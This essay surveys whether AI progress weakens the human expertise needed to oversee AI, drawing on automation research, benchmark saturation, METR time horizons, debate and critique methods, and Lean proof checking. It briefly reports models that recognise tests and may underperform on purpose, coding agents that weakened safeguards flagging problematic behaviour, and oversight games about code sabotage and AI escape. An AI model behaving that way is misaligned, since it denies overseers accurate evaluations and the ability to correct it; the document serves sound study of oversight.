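# Can AI progress erode the human capacity needed to oversee AI?

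## What overseeing AI requires and how progress could weaken it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring and testing AI systems and, where needed, correcting or stopping them. The people who do this need information about the system and the authority to act on what they find. Much AI law and company policy relies on such oversight. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the Act does not specify how those staff stay competent once AI does the routine work.

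This kind of competence may not last without deliberate effort. As AI systems improve, judging their work takes more expertise. Some researchers argue that the same improvement removes the practice, training posts and reliable data people need to develop that expertise. If they are right, societies are relying on a safeguard that their own use of AI weakens.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to appoint particular people, train them and fit them into its structure. It also judges oversight by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. By that standard, a person who approves everything is not overseeing anything, whatever their job title. At a minimum, an overseer must take over when the AI fails. Catching the AI's errors while it appears to be working is harder. The hardest task is judging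 when to trust the AI accurately enough that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

### Three jobs

A radiologist who reads head scans with an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding and gives a probability must read scans well enough to notice when the tool marks a harmless region or misses a bleed. That requires access to the scan itself as well as the tool's score, and some knowledge of where the tool tends to go wrong. The radiologist may have only minutes to decide, and must have the power to overrule the tool's report. Gaube and colleagues use this case to show that oversight comes in layers. The radiologist corrects one report for one patient. A clinical safety officer, who reviews many reports together, can see that the tool has started to miss bleeds in a certain group of patients. Compliance staff can require the hospital or the vendor to retrain the tool.

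A specialist who tests a model before release has to assess what the system can do, rather than approve a single output. This includes things its makers never intended, such as helping with a cyberattack or hiding its own failures. The tester needs to understand both the dangerous subject and how to test models, and needs access to the model and to records of how it reached its answers. The launch date limits the time for testing, and the tester can't check everything. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe that developers build AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. They add that testing long sequences costs far more than testing single answers. A tester therefore has to choose what to try, and choosing well is a large part of the skill. The findings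 matter only if the tester, or someone who listens to the tester, can delay the release.

A regulator oversees AI less directly, by judging a company's safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To decide whether to believe it, the regulator needs enough technical knowledge to see what a test result does and does not support, time to work through a long file, and legal power to demand more evidence or refuse permission. The weak point is the information the regulator receives. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) points out that if a summary omits an important qualification, an evaluator cannot recover it by applying the criteria perfectly. Evidence also goes out of date, so *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) defines a system's evaluability by whether it can keep generating and renewing the evidence a decision needs. Rost (2026)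 argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that forcing companies to publish information is effective against ordinary secrecy but becomes less so as the capability gap between system and overseer grows.

Gaube and colleagues concentrate on real-time oversight of systems in use. Extending their requirements to testers and regulators seems fair, because real-time overseers, testers and regulators all need expertise, information, time and authority. Having more of one does not make up for lacking another. For example, an official with the authority to approve a system cannot evaluate it without expertise.

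### The argument as a chain

The argument that AI progress could weaken oversight combines several claims. More capable systems produce work that is harder to evaluate, so overseers need more skill. But overseers who use AI for routine tasks get less practice and become less skilled. Employers who can give junior work to AI hire fewer juniors, which leaves fewer senior staff a decade later. AI-generated text and results mix into the data and literature that evaluators learn from and check work against, which makes their judgements less reliable. By the time institutions notice the problem, they no longer have the people who could fix it.

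The middle step of this chain, in which people lose skills they no longer practise, has reached general readers. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article of July 2026, asks when a hypothetical lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, and writing none, loses the ability to sense a strategic omission. The example is a good one because an omission leaves nothing on the page to check.

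Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human approval, and tired overseers approve quickly, especially when an explanation reads smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes, training can push the system towards confident, easily skimmed summaries, which tire and mislead the next overseer a little more. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever overseers approve outputs they haven't checked carefully.

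Each of these steps needs its own evidence. A study showing that doctors lose skill is not evidence about whether hospitals train fewer of them, and a fall in junior hiring does not show that the loss is permanent. AI can also strengthen oversight at several of these steps, for example by helping people check work they could not check alone.

### An older problem in automation

The claim about lost practice predates modern AI by decades. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where designers had automated whatever they could and left human operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that watching the system deprived operators of the practice they needed to take over.

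Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring a process may now control it like a novice. An expert can move a process to a new setting smoothly in a few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target and then struggles to tell whether a fault or their own handling is causing the swings. Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing what happens.

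Bainbridge also noticed that the people supervising automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand. They relied on skills that later operators could not be expected to have.

A company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator monitoring it therefore cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far the operator's judgement can be trusted. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task", a description that fits the reviewer of an advanced AI system at least as well as it fitted the plant operator.

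Bainbridge's 1983 paper also suggested remedies. Operators could take manual control for a short time in every shift or, where managers would reject that idea, practice on simulators. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general problem-solving strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

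### Gap, erosion and trap

People who worry about oversight often run together three claims that differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that there is an oversight gap, meaning that systems need more oversight than they get, and that the need is growing faster than the capacity to meet it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) examines AI companies that use AI to do their own research. Automated researchers produce more code and experiments per hour to check, and if progress speeds up, each decision carries higher stakes. But automation could also free human researchers to spend more time checking. AI agents also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them around the clock, which no human employee would accept. The paper distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight that actually takes place, since a company with all the experts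 it needs may still skip checks to save money. A gap can therefore open without anyone losing any skill. A widening gap also doesn't prove that control has failed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that existing safeguards may still be more than sufficient, and that a gap that has not changed may have been unsafe from the start.

The erosion claim is that using AI reduces people's capacity to oversee it, or, as Mitchell and colleagues put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". Some of what they describe is fatigue or inattention, as when users approve one request after another without reading, and a rest or a better interface may cure that. Deskilling, the loss of a skill or the failure ever to acquire it because a machine does the work, takes longer to repair. To the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell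 and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is still running. This difference is a good reason to think that overseeing agents is harder, but a weaker reason to think that people cannot learn to do it. The case that they cannot depends on studies of skill, such as the finding that doctors detected fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after their clinics adopted AI.

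Even real erosion can be offset. Gan and Gan describe future capacity as the current capacity that survives plus whatever new practice and training add. Some regulators already require such practice. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator who works too few shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

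In a governance trap, no available policy can restore effective oversight because the capacity needed to restore it has been lost. The economist Nguyen (2026), in *Epistemic Capital and Two-Trap Growth in the AI Era*, formally defines the trap as a threshold of evaluative capacity below which no feasible policy can restore that capacity. Two other works use "trap" more loosely, without implying that recovery is impossible. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, means a loop in which misplaced trust in AI weakens oversight, which encourages more use of AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists eight "governance traps", which are ways that rules can do more harm than good.

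Two curves based on invented numbers show why a gap and erosion together do not amount to a trap. Suppose two institutions each start with a capacity of 100 for checking AI work and lose a tenth of their remaining capacity every year. Their need for that capacity rises from 50 to 70 over ten years and then stays there. In year 10, both begin the largest retraining programme they can manage. Institution A teaches with simulators and outside instructors, and adds 8 points a year no matter how few of its own experts remain. Institution B relies on its own experienced staff to teach, so its programme adds 8 points a year if its capacity is at least 50, but only 2 if it is lower.

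| Year | Need | Capacity of A | Capacity of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 60 | 59 | 59 |
| 10 | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| 15 | 70 | 53 | 29 |
| 20 | 70 | 64 | 25 |
| 25 | 70 | 71 | 23 |
| 30 | 70 | 75 | 22 |

The curves are identical for the first ten years, so measuring skill over that decade could not tell the two institutions apart. Both have a gap from year 5 and have lost about two thirds of their capacity by year 10. A then climbs back above its need by year 25, while B falls towards 20 and stays there. They differ only in what retraining depends on, so anyone claiming that there is a trap needs evidence about what retraining depends on.

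The same programme would have worked if B had started it in year 6, with capacity at 53, but by year 7, with capacity at 48, it would have failed. If B could borrow instructors from elsewhere, its curve would become the same as A's, and B would never have been in a trap in the strict sense. Nguyen concedes something similar about the formal model, which leaves out evaluation tools and benchmarks imported from countries that kept their capacity.

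### Carrying evidence from one job to another

The radiologist, the tester and the regulator can each lose capacity, but not necessarily in the same way. Gan and Gan draw their evidence of weaker unaided performance from colonoscopy and aviation, where people repeat a well-defined task many times, much as the radiologist does. A pre-release tester works on a new system every few months and may never have had a manual routine to forget. If two specialists resign, a regulator's office can lose most of its capacity in a week, even though nobody's skill has faded.

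The older findings also apply to some kinds of oversight more than others. Bainbridge cited research showing that people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This is a serious problem for someone watching an agent run, but much less of one for an official who has a month to read a file. Lacking the relevant qualification, however, can prevent the official from assessing the file, while the radiologist can still examine the scan.

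Even within one institution, capacity can keep up with the workload in one role and fall behind in another. Gan and Gan compared the 2024 and 2025 records of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Submissions rose by 59.8 percent and the list of reviewers more than doubled, in the first year of a rule that widened the duty to review. The rule did not cover area chairs, who reconcile the reviews and help reach decisions. Their number grew by only 31.9 percent, so their average load rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. Counting only reviewers would have suggested that the conference's capacity was growing faster than its workload.

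## Why more capable systems are harder for people to evaluate

The argument starts from the claim that more capable systems need more skilled evaluators. The history of AI tests supports this claim. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer be used to compare them. Researchers then need harder questions, which fewer people can write because test writers usually have to know the answers.

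### From crowd workers to research mathematicians

In 2016, almost anyone who could read could help write a test for AI. Rajpurkar and colleagues built SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, from more than 100,000 questions that online crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Anyone could mark an answer by checking it against the paragraph it came from.

Seven years later, *GPQA* (Rein and colleagues, 2023) needed specialists both to write the questions and to check them. People who had doctorates, or were studying for them, wrote 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field answered 65 percent correctly, or 74 percent discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields did much worse, at 34 percent, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing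 among the four options would have given 25 percent. Rein and colleagues intended the questions to help researchers study how people might supervise a system that knows more than they do.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a still harder test, with 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects. Its organisers tried each question on the then-leading models and rejected any the models could answer. At launch, the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent using tools.

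The research group Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4, its set of research-level mathematics problems, saturated little more than a year after launch. The best score was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

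The same thing happens to tests that companies use for safety decisions. Chan and colleagues note that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. A saturated test still gives a lower bound on the model's ability, since it shows that the model can do the hardest task in the set. But to rule out a dangerous ability before release, testers need an upper bound, which requires a task the model fails.

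All these exams are also easier to grade than most real work. Experts settle the answers once, and a computer can then grade any number of models against them. Radiologists and safety testers have no answer key for their work. Evaluators also could not have relied on the models to flag their own mistakes. When *Humanity's Last Exam* came out, every model tested on it had a calibration error above 70 percent, so its stated confidence was very far from how often it was right.

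### When the answer key is wrong

Hard questions are also hard for the people who write them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or made no physical sense. It also dropped 11 questions while labelling the models' solutions, some because they were ill-posed or self-contradictory.

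The sample left out simple recall questions, so the error rate may not hold for the whole exam. But on these 99 questions, a physicist who made no mistakes would score only about 84 percent. If other subjects have similar problems, errors in the exam account for part of the gap between 74 percent and a perfect score. A model that scored well above a faultless expert would then be suspect, because it may have learned the exam's wrong answers. The exam's makers have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions.

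The usual way of selecting hard questions, which is to keep those that models fail, probably makes the problem worse. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that solves it correctly appears to fail, so the question is kept. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 30 have wrong official answers. If the models used as a filter can solve half of the 970 sound questions, 485 sound questions remain alongside the 30 faulty ones, and about 6 percent of the finished test is faulty. If better models can solve 90 percent of the sound questions, only 97 remain, and the same 30 faulty questions make up about 24 percent of the test.

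Careful review can remove faulty questions, but it requires the same rare specialists who could otherwise write new ones. The review also takes longer when the dispute is about a long chain of reasoning rather than a fact they can look up.

### The cost of a human baseline

A test score is easier to interpret next to a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Baselines become expensive as the tasks get longer. Suppose a tester has three people attempt each of 100 tasks and pays each person $150 an hour. Before recruitment costs, the baseline costs $45,000 if each task takes an hour, $720,000 if each takes 16 hours, and $7.2 million if each takes a working month of 160 hours.

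METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run into this problem repeatedly. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model has an even chance of succeeding. A five-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work alone.

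In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. For more recent models, it has doubled about every four months. At that rate, models go from one-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks in 16 months, and the price of the baseline in the example also rises sixteenfold.

METR has responded partly by estimating human completion times it has not measured. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. Even so, the extra tasks lowered the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated".

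METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November and included tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. It adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reran METR's calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. If those times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a reported horizon of five hours might then have a true horizon anywhere from about two hours to eleven and a half. The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so METR can say how fast models are improving with much more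 confidence than it can say how capable a particular model is. The doubling time could still be off if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

Human time is also an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

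*BRIDGE* (2026) offers a way to estimate how long a task would take a person without timing people on it. The method infers a task's difficulty from which models solve it, then converts that difficulty into human time using tasks that people have already timed. Its predictions matched the human times available for some newer tests. This could save a lot of money, but the conversion still depends on human measurements, and nobody knows whether it holds for tasks much longer than any that people have timed.

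### Finding people who will work without AI

Even a well-funded evaluator has to find skilled people who are willing to work without AI. In a METR trial in the first half of 2025, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20 percent. METR started a larger trial with newer tools that August. METR (2026) reported in February that the new data were unreliable, mainly because many more developers did not want to work without AI and refused to take part.

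The refusals make the trial understate the benefit of AI, because the developers who gain most from it have the most to lose by giving it up and so are the most likely to stay away. METR explains in its progress report that some participants also withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. Many developers now run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on a single task is no longer a very informative measure.

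The developers declined to program without AI because of preference and pay. Their refusal doesn't show that they have lost the ability, but it still makes it harder for evaluators to recruit a comparison group that works without AI. The developers who do agree to take part may also become steadily less typical of the profession.

### Models that recognise a test

A tester with good questions and a correct answer key can still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently during tests. METR reports that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, and that they can and do choose to behave better. They may also be able to underperform on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities. More expertise in the subject of the test does little to help testers detect this, so a virologist may be no better than anyone else at telling whether a model is holding back its knowledge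 of viruses. METR is considering highly realistic simulations as a remedy, but does not know whether they are feasible.

This difficulty barely arises with simpler systems. Rost contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS predicts little better than untrained volunteers, and outsiders struggle to assess it mainly because its owner keeps the method secret. A court could fix that by ordering disclosure, but publishing a frontier model's internals would not stop the model from recognising a test.

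Rost compares only six governance arrangements, and those that deal with the most capable systems also tend to be new or voluntary. Rost acknowledges that the comparison therefore can't show whether capability or weak institutions cause the problems. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), a companion paper on a hypothetical superintelligent authority, argues that separate safeguards would begin to fail together. Holding an institution to account and contesting its decisions normally work as independent checks. Both depend on someone being able to assess what the institution has done, so a large enough gap in ability would weaken both at once.

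### AI research as a test case

AI companies now face many of these problems in their own laboratories, where AI systems do a growing share of the research. Chan and colleagues list several ways this automation could widen the oversight gap, besides the growing volume of work to check. Automated research might rely on mathematics that the staff do not know. Researchers who no longer write the code could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors in it. A company that needs fewer researchers may also employ fewer, leaving fewer people to check the work.

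The gap could also narrow. More capable systems might make fewer mistakes than people do, which would reduce the need for oversight, and AI tools might take over part of the checking. Chan and colleagues draw an analogy with high-level programming languages, which let developers write far more complex software than they could in machine instructions and still get roughly what they intended. Few programmers can check the machine instructions that compilers produce from their code, and this mostly does no harm. But compilers rarely make errors, and the analogy is reassuring only to the extent that AI systems become as dependable.

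OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), one of the few sources of figures on this trend, estimates that the share of research tasks the company's agents completed without human help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, for tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. Agents succeeded unaided 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but 25 percent of the time when they wrote the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do, so the rise doesn't measure capability alone.

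These figures suggest that the need for oversight is rising, but they are weaker evidence of how much oversight takes place. Roughly two thirds of the longer tasks still failed or needed a person to step in, and a researcher who steps in sees what the agent has been doing. As agents finish more tasks alone, researchers step in less often, and a company has to schedule the reviews that used to happen when they did. It may well do so, in which case work that an agent finished without help may still have been reviewed.

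There is evidence that both the need for oversight and the capacity to provide it are growing. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Incidents of this kind increase the need for oversight, whether or not the agents were pursuing a goal of their own. EconoTimes reports that the number of working weeks OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment grew by 77 percent between January and September. OpenAI attributes the growth to new hires, transfers of existing staff and the aftermath of a security incident in July. The increase shows that a company can add capacity when it decides to, although more weeks of work do not guarantee that more errors are caught.

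Chan and colleagues propose a measure that would come closer to settling the matter. A company would count the defects in past AI-produced work and compare work that people had reviewed closely with work they had reviewed lightly or not at all. If close review left far fewer defects, the company would know what its reviewers were contributing, and if defects in reviewed work grew over time, it would know that they were falling behind. Chan and colleagues rate this as the most laborious of the oversight measures they suggest to companies. An easier experiment is to instruct an AI agent to sabotage research in a controlled setting and record how often the company's checks catch it. This tests what the checks can catch, which may differ from what they catch in everyday work.

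People still seem to have an advantage in deciding what is worth testing. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations as part of its November update, and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early answer of no. Models do not yet outclass human evaluators at the most important part of their job, but this also means that evaluators can't hand the job over to models when they run short of time.

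### Failures that anyone can see

Evaluating models does not always require more expertise as they improve, since ordinary people can still catch the best models making mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy and that at least some leading models get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colours of certain letters in a neon sign.

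The questions come in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five leading models had failed at least once in four attempts. A reviewer also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure would look absurd. Of the 18 models they tested, the best five answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Errors in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

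This is good evidence against the broad claim that people can no longer judge frontier models. People don't need expert training to see that a model has miscounted mugs, and the result is useful to a company that plans to have a model read gauges or forms. It is weaker evidence about expert work. A hospital can't infer from a mug count whether the model's advice on a rare disease is sound, and a regulator can't use one to judge a safety case.

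Finding the easy failures also takes more effort, though not more expertise, as they become rarer. If a model answers a type of question correctly 97 percent of the time, a tester needs about 100 independent tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. At 99.9 percent, the tester needs about 3,000. A computer can easily run and mark those tries if someone has already supplied the answers. A person reading them one by one would probably stop paying attention long before a failure appeared.

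Testers also can't rely on an old list of weaknesses, because models differ in what they get wrong. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared people with AI models on questions about images. On 518 of the questions, at least 85 percent of participants who knew what they were looking for answered correctly. Eleven strong models all got 261 of these right, and there were only two questions that nine or more of the models got wrong. The other failures were scattered, so knowing where one model went wrong would have given a tester only a rough idea of where to look in the next.

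Even here, people were not always a reliable standard of comparison. All eleven models correctly answered 18 questions that at most half of the participants got right. On questions where a model was right and people were wrong, participants agreed with one another only 70 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent on questions that both got right. A tester who used ordinary people's votes as the answer key would have risked marking a correct model wrong, and the main warning would have been the low agreement among participants.

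## Using AI and proof checkers to help people evaluate AI

Judging a piece of work often takes less skill than producing it. Most people can check that a finished sudoku follows the rules, even if they could not have solved it. If the same holds for advanced AI, evaluators need only enough skill to check a system's work, not to produce it. Tools can help them check work they could not check alone, and some of those tools may be AI systems.

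How much easier it is to check work than to do it depends on the work. A completed sudoku can be checked from the grid alone, but noticing that a contract lacks an important clause requires knowledge from outside the contract. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight research as the search for ways for a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger one. In much of this research, the goal is to turn work that is hard to judge into claims that are easier to check.

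### Critiques and debates

In the simplest method, critique, one model produces an answer, a second model lists possible faults in it, and a person checks each one. A reviewer who would never have thought to test a program on an empty file can easily do so after the critic suggests it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews early experiments in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The critics also reported some faults that did not exist. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were harder to critique, so it was not obvious that critics would keep up.

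Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds an opponent. Two equally capable models argue for different answers to a question over several rounds, and then a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks an answer. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to attack. An honest debater can point to the one weak step in a long argument, and the judge has to check only that step.

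The best-known early result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), in which human judges answered questions about a story that only the AI debaters could read. Judges answered 60 percent correctly without help and 88 percent after a debate. However, the debaters could quote the story, so part of the gain came from judges seeing more of the evidence. The gains were smaller in later experiments that gave judges the same information as the debaters. Those experiments are closer to the situation of a safety tester who can read all of a model's code but cannot follow it.

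In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps people correct mistaken beliefs. They chose little-known scientific and technological subjects and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is still not much better than chance. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several judges rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

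Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, but that drop could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. They used programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections before accepting them. These judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than they did without the critic.

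In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also did much less checking of their own once a critic had given an opinion. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that before relying on an AI critic, an organisation could test whether the critic beats the judge on cases with known answers, and whether the judge still does its own checking. The organisation could also save money by leaving out the rebuttals, since a single critique gave most of the benefit.

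People need the same test, because *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Most of the experiments behind that finding predate current models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Judges who struggle to follow a debate may do better with a more cooperative format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step and gave the judge the result. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's performance by 6.3 percent on average but made the two stronger judges slightly worse. The judge also depends more on the two models not making the same mistake.

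### Supervising a stronger model

Researchers have also studied whether a weak supervisor can train a strong model. Burns and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They trained a larger model on those flawed labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct labels. The larger model may already be able to do the task. If so, it uses the labels mainly to identify which task the trainers want, and it need not copy the mistakes.

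Suppose a small model is right 60 percent of the time, and a large model would reach 90 percent if trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 80 percent when trained on the small model's labels, the method has recovered two thirds of the gap. Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4, supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, could perform about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. But they knew this only because they had the correct answers. Without those answers, a supervisor could not tell whether the large model had reached 80 percent or had learned to reproduce the supervisor's errors. The method therefore reduces the expertise people need to train a system more than the expertise they need to evaluate it.

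In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. They measured strength with Elo ratings, as in chess. If the opponent's rating in a game is D points above the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)). The overseer therefore has a 50 percent chance when the ratings are equal and about a 9 percent chance when it is 400 points behind.

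Engels and colleagues measured models' general ability using people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer. A model's rating in a particular game may not rise as fast as its general ability, so they fitted a separate curve for each game and used it to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability. They also allowed for intermediate steps, in which each overseer helps produce a slightly stronger trusted overseer.

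| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden villain in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate fault in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge guessing at random is right half the time. Intermediate steps helped in some games, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, all four succeed only about 66 percent of the time.

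These projections come from simplified games played by models that are now old. The results also varied by game. In debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. A wider gap in ability between an AI and its overseer therefore hurts oversight more in some tasks than in others, and people can sometimes choose which task to use.

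### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Formal proof checking goes furthest in separating the skill of checking work from the skill of producing it. Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A comparatively small program called the kernel tests each step against the rules of logic, which requires no mathematical insight.

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with the company's AI model, Claude, and published the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

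They could do this quickly because they did not have to follow the argument. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors. Volunteers stated the hypothesis in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, Lean's expert-reviewed library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. One of them, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

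Proof checkers can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that several were found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to, but built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

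Checking on this scale also takes a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him access to one with 96 processor cores. He had the skill to evaluate the proof but depended on the company he was evaluating for the computer he needed.

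### What people still have to judge

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they think it means. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the cubes of two positive whole numbers never add up to the cube of another, and the same is true of all higher powers. The Xena post gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this at once.

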